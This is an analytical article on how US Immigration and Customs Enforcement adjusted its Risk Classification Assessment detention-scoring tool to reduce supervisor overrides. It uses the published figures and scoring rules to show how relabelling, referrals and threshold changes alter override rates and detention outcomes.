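# Side effects of adjusting government risk-scoring tools to reduce human overrides

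## Risk scores, thresholds and overrides in detention decisions

A government risk-scoring tool uses facts about a person to calculate a score, then turns the score into a recommendation for an official. Judges use such tools when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and child welfare workers use them when choosing which reports of neglect to investigate. The official can usually override the recommendation. If officials often do, the agency can press them to follow the tool more closely, or it can change the tool so that its recommendations match the decisions they already make. Changing the tool can affect who is released and who is detained, even though it may look like routine maintenance.

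The main documented case comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports noncitizens. In January 2013 ICE completed the national rollout of the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), a rule-based tool that recommends whether to detain or release a person the government is trying to deport. ICE then changed the tool's scoring, and the share of decisions that went against its recommendations fell from 21.9 to 7.6 percent.

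### From facts to a recommendation

A scoring tool of this kind assigns points to facts about a person. The number of points a fact earns is its weight. The tool adds up the points and compares the total with fixed thresholds, the scores at which a case moves from one risk level to the next. It then looks up the person's risk levels in a table called the decision matrix, which lists a recommendation for each combination.

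In a hypothetical case, ICE arrests a driver in 2013 after the police stop him for driving without a license. The weights used here are real. Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed them in *Manipulating Risk* from files that ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), released after a lawsuit. The RCA keeps two sums, one for danger to public safety and one for flight risk, the chance that the person will evade hearings or deportation. The traffic charge counts as a low-severity offense and adds 2 public safety points. A conviction for the same offense three years earlier adds 2 more, which makes 4. Ties to the community lower the flight risk score. The driver gets −1 for living with his immediate family, −1 for at least six months at the same address, −2 for a child who is a US citizen and −1 for valid government identification, which makes −5.

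In 2013, the matrix below applied to ordinary cases, in which no law required detention and the officer had found no special vulnerability such as a serious illness. A bond is money that secures a person's release until the case ends.

| Flight risk | Low public safety risk (0 to 4) | Medium public safety risk (5 to 11) | High public safety risk (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−5 or less) | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
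| Medium (−4 to 1) | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| High (2 or more) | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

The driver falls in the top left cell, so the tool recommends release. One more old traffic conviction would have added a point and raised him to medium public safety risk. Moving to a new apartment two months before the arrest would have worsened his flight score by a point and made him a medium flight risk. Either change would have removed the recommendation to release him.

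Officials set the threshold between 4 and 5, and they can move it. The arithmetic does not determine where it belongs. Evans and Koulish asked DHS for the data that justified the choice of factors and their weights, and the department produced no such documents.

### Overrides, referrals and deference

An override is a final decision that differs from the tool's recommendation. It is harsher if the supervisor detains someone the tool recommended releasing, and more lenient if the supervisor releases someone the tool recommended detaining. An override does not have to change whether the person is detained or released. For example, refusing bond to someone the tool rated eligible for it is also a harsher override.

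"Supervisor to determine" is a referral with no recommendation. The supervisor can detain or release the person without overriding the tool, and so doesn't have to explain a departure from it.

The override rate, which is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions, depends on whether referrals are counted as decisions. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) lists 228,095 decisions between July 30, 2012 and December 31, 2013. Supervisors overrode the tool in 49,861 of them, and another 41,971 were referrals, where no override was possible. The override rate is 21.9 percent with referrals included and 26.8 percent without them. ICE includes referrals in both the 21.9 percent figure and the later 7.6 percent figure.

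Officers are allowed to override risk scores partly because every tool leaves out relevant factors. DHS officials acknowledged from the outset that the RCA did not account for several matters that should bear on detention, including threats to national security, conditions in the person's home country, arrival in the United States as a minor, and eligibility for visas reserved for victims of crime and trafficking. A supervisor can take these into account.

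The law often demands individual judgment as well. Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does, and fourteen more insist on human discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on the understanding that judges stay free to decide how much weight to give them. Green connects these rules to an old tension in front-line public work, where officials must treat everyone alike but also respond to each person's circumstances.

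The wish for fewer overrides comes from the goal of consistency. ICE has 24 field offices, and their practices differed. Some automatically detained anyone arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. A national tool cannot even out these differences if each office overrides it to follow local custom.

Overrides also take time, because a supervisor must write a justification for each one. This comes at the end of an assessment process that can involve 178 questions and that the DHS Office of Inspector General estimates adds 15 to 30 minutes to every intake interview. Overrides also leave an awkward record, since the file then contains both the agency's assessment in favor of release and its decision to detain. An agency that expects scrutiny would rather have the two agree. In ICE's case, the most likely reader of such a file is an auditor because, according to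 Evans and Koulish, ICE does not show the assessment to immigration judges or to the detained person's lawyer.

ICE told the inspector general that some overrides are "not only expected, but even desirable", but it listed the override rate among its measures of the tool's performance. The inspector general objected that such measures show only whether the recommendations match the decisions officers would have made anyway. The objection seems right. A low override rate is evidence that officers and the tool agree, but they can agree and both be wrong. The agreement can arise because officers have started to follow the tool or because the tool has been changed to fit their decisions.

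How much a change to the tool affects the people it scores depends on deference, officers' tendency to follow a recommendation because the tool made it. Researchers also call this automation bias. It can mean failing to act because the system gave no alert, or following its advice despite contrary evidence. Green cites London police who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The opposite failing is distrust of algorithms, which leads people to discount accurate advice. Green reads the research up to 2022 as showing that people are bad at telling which advice to reject, so both failings can easily occur in the same office. If ICE supervisors deferred completely, every threshold change that altered a recommendation would alter somebody's detention. Even a complete rewrite of the tool would change only ICE's own statistics if supervisors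 ignored it. Their actual level of deference is somewhere between these extremes, and estimating it requires evidence about the decisions they make.

### The Risk Classification Assessment

The RCA grew out of a review of the whole detention system, which Schriro (2009) reported to ICE in *Immigration Detention Overview and Recommendations* after visiting 25 facilities. On September 1, 2009, ICE was holding 31,075 people at more than 300 sites, nearly all built and run as jails or prisons. Yet immigration detention is a civil measure meant to hold people for removal, not to punish them, and most of those in custody had a low propensity for violence. About half had felony convictions, and 11 percent of that group had committed violent crimes. Schriro recommended that ICE develop new assessment and classification tools and use them to hold and supervise people in settings that fit their risk.

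Koulish recounts in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* that ICE adapted the RCA from criminal court tools that had reduced pretrial detention, and that advocates expected a similar reduction in immigration detention. ICE, however, told the inspector general that the tool's main goals were consistency, transparency and closer alignment of field office decisions with its policies and priorities. ICE headquarters did not track how many of the people the tool recommended for release later absconded.

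How one judges the later changes depends on what one thinks the RCA is for. If it is meant to measure risk, adjusting it to match officers' habits distorts the measurement, which is roughly Evans and Koulish's view. If it is meant to set down policy, an agency may revise it like any other policy, though calling the results "risk" is then misleading.

ICE piloted the tool in its Baltimore and Washington field offices from July 2012 and extended it nationwide between November 2012 and the end of January 2013. Officers had to complete an assessment for nearly every adult entering ICE custody. The main exception was for people whom the law required ICE to detain and who would probably leave the country within five days. According to figures that Koulish cites, ICE ran the tool on only 168,087 of the 554,247 people it processed in fiscal year 2013, partly because this exception covered many people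 and partly because the rollout came midway through the fiscal year.

An assessment begins with intake, when officers enter the person's identity, criminal record, immigration history and deportation charges into ICE's databases. Much of the RCA then fills itself in from those entries. It has four modules, which the officer completes in this order:

- **Special vulnerability.** The officer asks about and looks for serious illness, disability, infirmity from old age, pregnancy, nursing, sole care of a dependent, danger because of sexual orientation or gender identity, and a history of persecution, abuse or trafficking. In the original version, a vulnerable person whom the law did not require ICE to detain received either a release recommendation, if both risk levels were low, or a referral.
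- **Mandatory detention.** The tool checks the deportation charges and any earlier removal order to establish whether the law requires detention.
- **Public safety.** Points come mainly from charges and convictions, and also from open warrants, past violations of supervision and suspected gang membership.
- **Flight risk.** Most of the points depend on interview answers about family, housing, work and drug use, together with the person's immigration history.

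The tool has four possible outputs. "Detain in the custody of this service" means detention without bond, so the person can be released only if an immigration judge rules in their favor. "Detain, eligible for bond" includes a suggested bond amount. In the first version, this was $1,000 for each point of the combined public safety and flight scores, so a person with 12 public safety points and 2 flight points would face a bond of $14,000. The third output is referral, and the fourth is release under community supervision.

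From the beginning, the tool rarely recommended release. It did so in 1,558 of the 228,095 cases in the inspector general's count, or 0.7 percent. Koulish analyzed 592 assessments from the Baltimore office in spring 2013 and found that one reason was that only 4.9 percent of people were scored as a low flight risk. A score of −5 requires several family and community ties, so the hypothetical driver is unusual. In 2017 ICE removed the release recommendation from the tool.

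The officer who ran the assessment then marks whether they agree with the result and can add comments. A supervisor makes the final decision, working from a screen that shows the person's name, age, nationality and case status, the two risk levels, the findings on vulnerability and mandatory detention, and the recommendation. The supervisor can open the individual factors behind the risk levels but does not have to. A supervisor who departs from the recommendation must type a reason into a comments field. Koulish adds that the supervisor never sees the person, but cites only a private conversation as support. If this is generally true, supervisors get most of their information from the screen, and one would expect them to defer to the recommendation.

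### Mandatory and discretionary detention

The RCA's scores have little effect on the detention decision for many people, because US immigration law makes detention mandatory for certain groups. As the law stood in 2020, these included people in expedited removal (a fast procedure, without a hearing, for recent arrivals), people who had returned after an earlier deportation, some people with final removal orders, and people whose deportation charges rested on particular kinds of conviction. Those convictions can be for offenses much less serious than violent crime, including drug possession. Schriro reported that 66 percent of people in ICE custody in September 2009 were subject to mandatory detention, and Koulish found that the same was true of 63 percent of the Baltimore arrestees whose type of removal case was identifiable. Where the charges trigger mandatory detention, the RCA recommends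 detention without bond whatever the scores, which then only set the security level inside the facility.

Everyone else falls under discretionary detention, which means ICE may hold them until their case ends but does not have to. For these people, a change to the weights, thresholds or matrix can reverse the recommendation.

An immigration judge can correct a bad detention decision, but the first decision often stands. Review is not automatic, so the detained person has to ask for a hearing and show there that he or she is neither dangerous nor likely to flee. Evans and Koulish cite a study of deportation cases from 2007 to 2012 in which 14 percent of detained people had a lawyer, compared with 66 percent of those who were not detained. They also report that judges had refused bond in about 54 percent of hearings since 2001. People granted bond must still find the money. The legal minimum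 was $1,500, and the median after a judge's review was $8,000.

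## The arithmetic of lowering an override rate

An agency can lower its override rate by changing the tool's recommendations or by changing its officers' decisions. The rate alone doesn't show which changed, or whether the overrides were harsher or more lenient than the tool's recommendations.

An agency can lower its override rate in four ways. It can change the tool's weights, thresholds or decision matrix until the recommendations match what officers already do. It can get officers to follow the tool more often, through training, closer supervision or good evidence that the tool is right. It can turn recommendations into referrals, which nobody can override. It can also make overriding harder, for instance by requiring a longer justification or a second signature, so that officers give up the overrides they care least about.

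Overriding can become harder without anyone intending it. In *The Human Factor*, a working paper on 1.4 million RCA assessments, Koulish and Calvo (2019) reasoned that busy offices would record fewer objections, because reading a file and writing down a disagreement both take time. If so, a rise in arrests could lower the override rate with no change in the tool or in anyone's opinion of it.

### ICE's counts for 2012 and 2013

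The DHS Office of Inspector General also broke down the 228,095 decisions by what the tool recommended and what the supervisor decided. Each row below is a recommendation, and the last three columns are final decisions.

| Recommendation | All cases | Detained without bond | Detained, eligible for bond | Released under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 |
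| Detain, eligible for bond | 64,892 | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 |
| Release under supervision | 1,558 | 252 | 267 | 1,039 |
| Referral (no recommendation) | 41,971 | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 |
| Total | 228,095 | 178,073 | 30,436 | 19,586 |

In 42,957 of the 49,861 overrides, the tool recommended bond and the supervisor refused it. Supervisors also detained 519 people whom the tool recommended releasing, 267 of them with the option of bond. In total, 43,476 overrides, or 87 percent, were harsher than the tool's recommendation. The remaining 6,385 were more lenient.

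ICE's 21.9 percent override rate mostly reflects disagreement about bond. Supervisors departed from 72 percent of bond recommendations, a third of release recommendations and 2.0 percent of recommendations to detain without bond. Excluding the referrals, the overall rate is 26.8 percent.

### The same decisions under other labels

If ICE had relabelled every bond recommendation as detention without bond, and supervisors had made the same decision in every case, the override rate, counting referrals, would have fallen from 21.9 to 10.9 percent. The 42,957 refusals of bond would have counted as agreement. The 17,933 cases in which supervisors followed the tool's recommendation and allowed bond would have become overrides, and the 4,002 releases would have remained overrides. Adding the 2,383 departures from the original no-bond recommendations and the 519 from release recommendations gives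 24,837 overrides.

The relabelling would also reverse the supervisors' apparent bias, because 98 percent of the 24,837 overrides would be more lenient than the tool. An auditor who saw only the new figures might well conclude that ICE's supervisors were too lenient.

The change would affect the people in those cases if supervisors deferred to the relabelled recommendations. If supervisors had departed from them as rarely as they did from the existing no-bond ones, 2.0 percent of the time, they would have allowed bond or release in about 1,290 of the 64,892 cases, rather than the actual 21,935. ICE would have held about 20,600 more people without bond, and its override rate would have dropped to 1.8 percent.

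That figure is a hypothetical upper bound, and the true effect would probably have been much smaller. According to Evans and Koulish, the tool at first reserved no-bond recommendations for people whose charges triggered mandatory detention and people who had returned after a removal order. During 2013 ICE added people in expedited removal. Supervisors had little legal room to release many of these people, so the 2.0 percent reflects the law at least as much as deference. They would usually have had that room in the relabelled cases. Supervisors might also have started to discount a tool that recommended detention so often. The simulation in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes that a judge becomes less responsive after too many recommendations to detain. Some of the 17,933 people whom ICE allowed bond could not have paid it, so they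 would have stayed in detention with or without the offer.

The lower bound is zero, but the true figure is unlikely to be that low. Actual releases fell by about half when ICE removed the release recommendation in 2017, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. If supervisors in 2013 had moved a tenth of the way toward the 2.0 percent departure rate, about 2,100 more people would have lost the chance of bond.

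Referrals can lower the override rate even more than relabelling can. Referring all 64,892 bond cases to the supervisor would have eliminated 46,959 overrides without changing any decision. The override rate would have been 1.3 percent, and the tool would have made no recommendation in 47 percent of cases. Excluding referrals from the denominator barely helps reveal this, because the rate still falls from 26.8 to 2.4 percent. Readers have to check the share of referrals alongside the override rate to detect this maneuver.

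An increase in referrals doesn't explain the drop in ICE's override rate, because referrals fell from 18.4 percent of cases in the first period to 15.7 percent between January and August 2014. The override rate for those months was 7.6 percent, or about 9.0 percent with referrals left out, which is still only a third of the original 26.8 percent. ICE may, however, have changed which cases the tool referred.

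The two remaining methods change decisions directly. Supervisors could have lowered the override rate to 10.9 percent under the original labels by accepting the tool's advice in 25,024 of the cases where they refused bond. Extra paperwork that halved every kind of override would have produced the same rate. The table compares these possibilities, with referrals counted in every rate.

| Scenario | Override rate | Decisions to detain without bond |
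|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2012 and 2013 | 21.9% | 178,073 |
| ICE relabels bond recommendations as no bond, decisions unchanged | 10.9% | 178,073 |
| ICE relabels them, and supervisors depart from 2.0% | 1.8% | about 198,700 |
| ICE replaces bond recommendations with referrals, decisions unchanged | 1.3% | 178,073 |
| Supervisors accept the bond recommendation in 25,024 more cases | 10.9% | 153,049 |
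| Paperwork halves every kind of override | 10.9% | about 157,700 |
| ICE relabels bond recommendations, then paperwork halves every kind of override | 5.4% | about 190,100 |

Three of the scenarios end with an override rate of 10.9 percent, but the number of people held without bond differs among them by as much as 25,000. Requiring paperwork for overrides has opposite effects depending on what the tool recommends by default. Under the original labels, most overrides were harsher than the recommendation, so discouraging them would have let more people have bond. After relabelling, nearly all overrides would be more lenient, so the same paperwork would keep about 12,000 more people detained without bond.

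### Thresholds and the cost of errors

Whether detaining fewer people is an improvement depends on which people are detained and how bad each kind of mistake is. A short calculation connects these factors to the tool's thresholds.

Let *p* be the probability that a person will flee or commit a crime if released. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly detaining someone who would have done neither, and *L* the cost of wrongly releasing someone who does. Detaining the person is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Releasing the person is a mistake with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pL*. Detention has the lower expected cost when

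*pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

If a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. An agency that lowers its threshold from 20 to 10 percent, with the same estimates of risk, has therefore in effect gone from treating a wrongful release as four times as bad to treating it as nine times as bad, whether or not anyone there discussed the change.

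If 1,000 people each have a 15 percent risk of fleeing or offending, an agency with a detention threshold of 20 percent releases all of them, and about 150 flee or offend. With a threshold of 10 percent, it detains all of them, including about 850 who would not have fled or offended.

The RCA's thresholds are in points, so nobody can calculate the cost ratio they imply without knowing how points correspond to probabilities. But the direction of a change is clear enough. The hypothetical driver from the previous section has 4 public safety points, which puts him at the top of the low range. If ICE lowered that limit by a point, he would become a medium risk with the same record. ICE could defend the change by using data on what released people did to show that people who score 4 are more dangerous than it had assumed. It could also say openly that it now cares less about wrongful detention,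 relative to wrongful release, than it used to, which is a policy decision officials can answer for. The fact that officers often detain people who score 4 is neither outcome data nor a policy decision, though it might be indirect evidence that these people are more dangerous than ICE had assumed.

It might also reflect the officers' own cost ratio, which can differ from the one the public would choose. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers become more punitive if their superiors punish them more severely for releasing the wrong person than for detaining a harmless one. In the formula, these officers add the damage to their own careers to *L*. A tool that copies their decisions also copies the effect of this career concern, and applies it in offices where nobody had that concern.

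The formula is simplified: it ignores bond, the usual middle course, and uses the same *W* for everyone. Detaining a child's only caregiver does more harm than detaining a single adult, which justifies a higher threshold for the caregiver. The RCA handles such differences in its vulnerability module, separately from the scores.

### How the tool and its officers shape each other

ICE told the DHS Office of Inspector General that it chose its adjustments by comparing the tool's recommendations with field office decisions for every category of crime and every flight risk factor, then assessing the likely effect of many possible changes. Field offices also gave their views. In a January 2014 memo, ICE told those offices that the new scoring would bring the tool closer to the agency's priorities and to the decisions its users were making.

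Adjusting a tool to reduce overrides resembles fitting a statistical model to predict past decisions, but the tool partly shaped those decisions. After officers override a recommendation, the agency edits the tool to match them. Officers who defer to the tool then follow the new recommendation, including some who would have decided otherwise. When the agency next compares recommendations with decisions, it finds closer agreement, which looks like confirmation that the edit was right and encourages another.

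Such a loop can make a common practice nearly universal. In 2012 and 2013, supervisors refused bond in 66 percent of the cases where the tool recommended it. Under the upper-bound scenario above, they would refuse it in 98 percent. The third of cases in which a supervisor saw grounds for bond or release would almost disappear from the record, and a later analyst would find little evidence that bond or release had ever been considered. Outcomes would be unlikely to reveal the mistake either, since a detained person has no chance to attend a hearing voluntarily. The loop can also make decisions more lenient, if the agency edits the tool to match officers who release people with strong family ties and other officers follow.

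Once a loop like this is running, it is hard to tell how much of a fall in the override rate comes from the tool. Koulish and Calvo found that disagreement with one version of the RCA fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 in the year after the November 2012 election, while that version stayed in use. They think officers may have got used to it. With a later version, disagreement rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 as the 2016 election approached. Their measure consists mainly of supervisor overrides but also includes objections by the officers who ran the assessments, so it isn't exactly comparable with ICE's figures.

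ICE attributes the drop from 21.9 to 7.6 percent to the changes it made in August 2013 and January 2014. If Koulish and Calvo are right that officers got used to the tool, ICE overstates the effect of those changes. But by August 2013, during the year in which disagreement halved, ICE had changed how the RCA handled expedited removal, so some of what looks like officers adapting may be the effect of that correction.

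### The case for adjusting the tool

Expedited removal is also the best argument for letting overrides change a tool. In its first months, the RCA used risk scores to make recommendations for people in expedited removal, and it often recommended detention with eligibility for bond even though the law made their detention mandatory. Supervisors kept changing the result to detention without bond. By February 2013 this was the largest single cause of overrides, when the overall rate was 25 percent according to Evans and Koulish. ICE then made the tool recommend detention without bond for the whole group.

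The overrides had exposed an error in the tool, and correcting it was right, even if one objects to the law. The correction would have lowered the override rate while leaving most outcomes unchanged. Some of the 42,957 refusals of bond in the table of counts were expedited removal cases, so supervisors could not lawfully have accepted all the bond recommendations they rejected. The published figures don't separate these cases from the rest.

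Drunk driving was the second largest cause of overrides. In roughly 30 percent of cases with a drunk driving charge or conviction, supervisors overrode a recommendation of bond and detained the person without bond. Some field offices did this by custom, though no law required it. ICE planned to check that the tool scored these cases according to current policy and to change the scoring if necessary. If "current policy" meant this custom, changing the national tool to match would spread it to offices that had been granting bond.

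Officers can also know things that the tool leaves out. A supervisor may learn that a witness is afraid of the person, or that the person's daughter is having surgery next week, which makes him very unlikely to leave. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Giving a machine learning model more information about the cases made it better at predicting these judges' decisions and worse at predicting those of the judges who underperformed. The better judges seem to have picked out what was relevant in the extra information. The sample is small and the review calls the evidence suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat all overrides alike. An agency that adjusts its tool to the average officer combines decisions that draw on useful information with decisions that only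 add noise.

The wider record on overrides is discouraging. Green cites evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release, which increases detention. As an exception, he cites an evaluation that found child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Judges using the same risk tool can make both good and bad overrides. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a tool in Virginia would have lengthened sentences for young people if judges had followed it, and that their overrides limited the harm. Judges using that tool also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Virginia could have eliminated both kinds of override by adjusting the tool to match the judges' decisions. Its recommendations would then have spared young defendants the longer sentences, but they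 would also have reproduced the racial gap.

### Telling a correction from a copied bias

An agency that has good reasons to adjust its tool should be able to produce evidence other than the overrides. The kind of evidence depends on what the agency says is wrong with the tool.

If the claim is that the tool misstates the law or national policy, the agency can point to the statute or written policy, which should predate the overrides. Expedited removal easily meets this test, but on the evidence above the drunk-driving overrides don't. ICE headquarters could still have adopted a national no-bond rule and defended it on its merits.

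The agency needs data on outcomes to test a claim that the tool underestimates some people's risk. Officers and offices differ, so some people with a given score and record are released while similar people stay in detention. The agency can look at released people with the features that usually lead officers to override, and check whether they fled or offended more often than other released people with the same score. If so, the officers had noticed a real risk; otherwise, the overrides reflected habit or prejudice. The comparison is imperfect because officers may have released the safest members of the group for reasons not recorded in the file.

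Decisions by immigration judges offer a further check. The DHS Office of Inspector General noted that ICE did not evaluate how often judges granted bond to people ICE had decided not to release. ICE replied that it never intended the RCA to predict judges' rulings. That is a fair description of the tool's purpose, but the rulings would still be useful because judges at bond hearings consider danger and flight risk, which the tool also scores. If judges regularly granted bond to a group that supervisors regularly refused to release, ICE would have a reason to hesitate before changing the tool to match the supervisors' decisions. The evidence would be partial because judges see only the people who ask for a hearing.

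If the claim is that officers know a relevant fact the tool omits, the agency should be able to name that fact. The obvious place to look is the written reasons supervisors give for overriding the RCA. If a fact recurs in those reasons across many offices, the agency can add it to the tool as a new factor with its own weight. This is a much narrower remedy than lowering a threshold, which also raises the risk level of people to whom the fact doesn't apply.

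Overrides that cluster in a few offices suggest local custom, and overrides that differ by race or nationality among people with the same score suggest bias. An agency has to compare overrides both between offices and within them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes research finding that the racial gap in incarceration widened after a risk tool was introduced. One cause was that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, which a comparison confined to single counties would have missed. Another was that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which a comparison of county averages could have missed.

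An agency can also check a change quickly, without data, by asking whether it would still make the change if doing so raised the override rate. The expedited removal change passes this check, because the old recommendation was legally wrong no matter how many supervisors had accepted it. If a change fails, the only reason for making it is that the tool would agree with officers more often.

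## The released scoring rules: what ICE changed in 2014 and 2015

ICE rewrote the RCA's scoring in January 2014 and again in February 2015. The rules from before and after each rewrite are public, so anyone can score the same person under each version and compare the recommendations. In 2014 ICE made the tool harsher on people with criminal records and more lenient toward people without them, and told its field offices to expect fewer overrides. In 2015 ICE made flight risk depend mostly on when a person had entered the country, and removed bond from the tool's recommendations.

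### Rebuilding the algorithm from documents

Evans and Koulish worked from more than 1,700 pages that DHS released to settle their lawsuit, including business rules for the software, training courses and memos to officers about scoring changes. The most useful file is a spreadsheet that lists the points for each factor, the severity of each criminal offense and the recommendation for each combination of risk levels, along with every change ICE made to them. Evans and Koulish have put all the files online.

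The files contain 19 versions of the tool. Some belong to the 2012 pilot, and three took effect on consecutive days in January 2014. Evans and Koulish group the versions into three periods: July 2012 to mid-January 2014, January 2014 to February 2015, and February 2015 onward. This grouping makes the history easier to follow but hides smaller edits. In November 2012, for example, ICE cut the points for violating the conditions of supervision from 4 to 3. The 2013 correction for expedited removal also falls within the first period.

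Readers can use rules like these to work out what the tool would recommend for any given set of facts, and to spot plain errors. For example, the spreadsheet treats people as subject to mandatory detention if ICE charges them as deportable for violating a protection order, although Congress left that charge out of the mandatory detention law. Evans and Koulish think the mistake may have affected thousands of people, but that number is a guess, because the spreadsheet doesn't record how many people ICE scored with it.

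Some memos and guides also explain why ICE made a change. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence that supported the scoring changes and received none, although ICE told the inspector general that it had rigorously analyzed recommendations and decisions before making them. Either that analysis left no documents or DHS did not produce them. DHS certified that it had handed over everything it had on three subjects, including guidance to supervisors on when they may override the tool, but the evidence behind the weights was not one of the three. The missing documents are therefore only weak evidence that ICE never tested the weights. The inspector general's finding that headquarters did not track who absconded is better evidence.

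### How the first version scored public safety

The public safety score starts with the charge or conviction that brought the person to ICE's attention. The offense adds 2 points if its severity is low, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if in the highest group. The first version rated drug possession and most traffic offenses as low; petty larceny, assault and illegal re-entry after deportation as moderate; robbery and arson as high; and intentional homicide and kidnapping as highest. The tool counted convictions, pending charges and dropped charges, but not dismissed charges. The documents don't explain how an officer should tell a dropped charge from a dismissed one.

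The tool then adds points for the most serious earlier conviction, with fewer points for most offenses as they get older.

| Age of earlier conviction | Low severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 to 10 years | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 to 15 years | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Over 15 years | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Any remaining convictions add up to 4 points between them, and two or more remaining charges for violent crimes add up to 5. The officer enters the last items by hand. An open warrant for a violent crime adds 5 points, an escape from a secure facility 7, and suspected gang membership 7.

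ICE had a separate rule for domestic violence and driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, which it called "special public safety factors." A charge for either one got 7 points, the same as homicide, even though both were on ICE's low-severity list. One arrest for either was enough to make a person a medium public safety risk, even without a conviction.

Evans and Koulish argue that ICE knew this overstated the danger, because the tool removed the special points when it chose a detained person's security level. That inference seems too strong. A drunk driver endangers people on the road but not in a cell, and a man who beats his wife may be no threat to other detainees, so the two scores can reasonably differ. But ICE still needed a reason to think 7 points was right for the release decision, and the files don't contain one.

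### January 2014: harsher on criminal records

ICE lowered the public safety thresholds in 2014, so people reached the medium and high levels with fewer points. It raised the flight risk thresholds that year. The table shows both sets, including the further change to flight risk in 2015.

| Risk level | First version | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety: low | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
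| Public safety: medium | 5 to 11 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Public safety: high | 12 or more | 9 or more | 9 or more |
| Flight: low | −5 or less | −2 or less | 1 or less |
| Flight: medium | −4 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| Flight: high | 2 or more | 3 or more | 9 or more |

At the same time, ICE raised several offenses from low to moderate severity, including domestic violence, prostitution and possession of drugs other than marijuana. Suppose ICE arrests a man only for being in the country unlawfully, and he has one conviction, from two years ago, for possessing cocaine. That conviction was worth 2 points under the first version, making him a low public safety risk, but 4 points from January 2014, making him a medium risk.

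Neither change would have had this effect without the other. He would still have been rated low risk with 4 points under the old thresholds or with 2 points under the new ones, so an auditor who tested each change separately would have found that neither affected him.

If ICE cites a drug conviction in the deportation charges, detention is generally mandatory and the score doesn't affect release. The new score therefore matters mainly for people like this man, whom ICE charges on other grounds.

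Traffic offenses kept their 2 points, so only the threshold changes affected them. The hypothetical driver from the first section, who has 4 points for two traffic offenses, was a low public safety risk in 2013 but would have been a medium one in 2014. Evans and Koulish say that any two traffic offenses in the last five years had this result, but under the scoring they describe, it happens only if one of the offenses brought the person to ICE. If both are past convictions, the second adds just 1 point, and the total of 3 is still low.

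Raising the severity level of domestic violence probably had little effect on release, because the offense already earned 7 points as a special factor whatever its level. The change would mainly have affected the security classification of people who stayed in detention.

Drunk driving shows more clearly how the new thresholds worked. It was the second largest cause of overrides in early 2013, because some offices refused bond to anyone with a drunk driving arrest. In 2014 ICE kept the arrest at 7 points. But a person with that arrest and one recent traffic conviction has 9 points, and the new thresholds moved that score from the middle of the medium range to high. If the person also had a high flight risk, the tool now recommended detention without bond instead of bond. A person with only the drunk driving arrest stayed at medium, so the change moved the national tool only part of the way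 toward the practice of ICE's strictest offices.

Some of the increases are easy to defend. The first version rated a general code for sexual exploitation of a minor as low severity, the same as driving without a license, and ICE raised it to high. Anyone reading the list would have spotted that mistake, even without data on overrides.

ICE also lowered the severity of petty larceny, illegal re-entry, passing bad checks and dealing in stolen property from moderate to low. As a result, the score of a person with a recent petty larceny conviction and one other minor conviction fell from 5 points to 3, which changed their public safety risk from medium to low despite the tighter thresholds.

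### January 2014: more credit for family and home

ICE changed the flight risk score to give more credit to people with settled lives. It raised the credits for living with immediate family, spending six months at one address, and owning property from 1 point to 3 each. The credit for having a spouse or child with US citizenship rose from 2 points to 3. ICE also raised the penalties for having fled before or broken the terms of a bond from 1 point to 2 each.

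A score of −2 was now enough for a low flight risk rating, so a person could qualify just by living with immediate family, if nothing else in the file counted against them. The hypothetical driver, who had only just reached the old limit of −5, would have scored −10 in 2014.

ICE also rewrote the decision matrix. The table below covers cases with no mandatory detention, removal order or special vulnerability. "Bond" means detention with eligibility for bond.

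| Public safety risk | Flight risk | First version | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Referral | Release | Referral |
| Low | High | Bond | Referral | Referral |
| Medium | Low | Referral | Referral | Referral |
| Medium | Medium | Referral | Referral | Detain without bond |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain without bond |
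| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

The 2014 matrix was more lenient than the first for people with a low public safety risk, and harsher for most people with a high risk. Someone with relatives nearby, a recent address and no criminal record has a flight score of −1. The tool referred such a person to the supervisor in 2013 and recommended release in 2014.

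The man with the cocaine conviction did not benefit from this. If his flight risk was medium, both versions of the tool referred him to the supervisor, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show no change. But if ICE had left drug possession at low severity, the 2014 matrix would have recommended his release.

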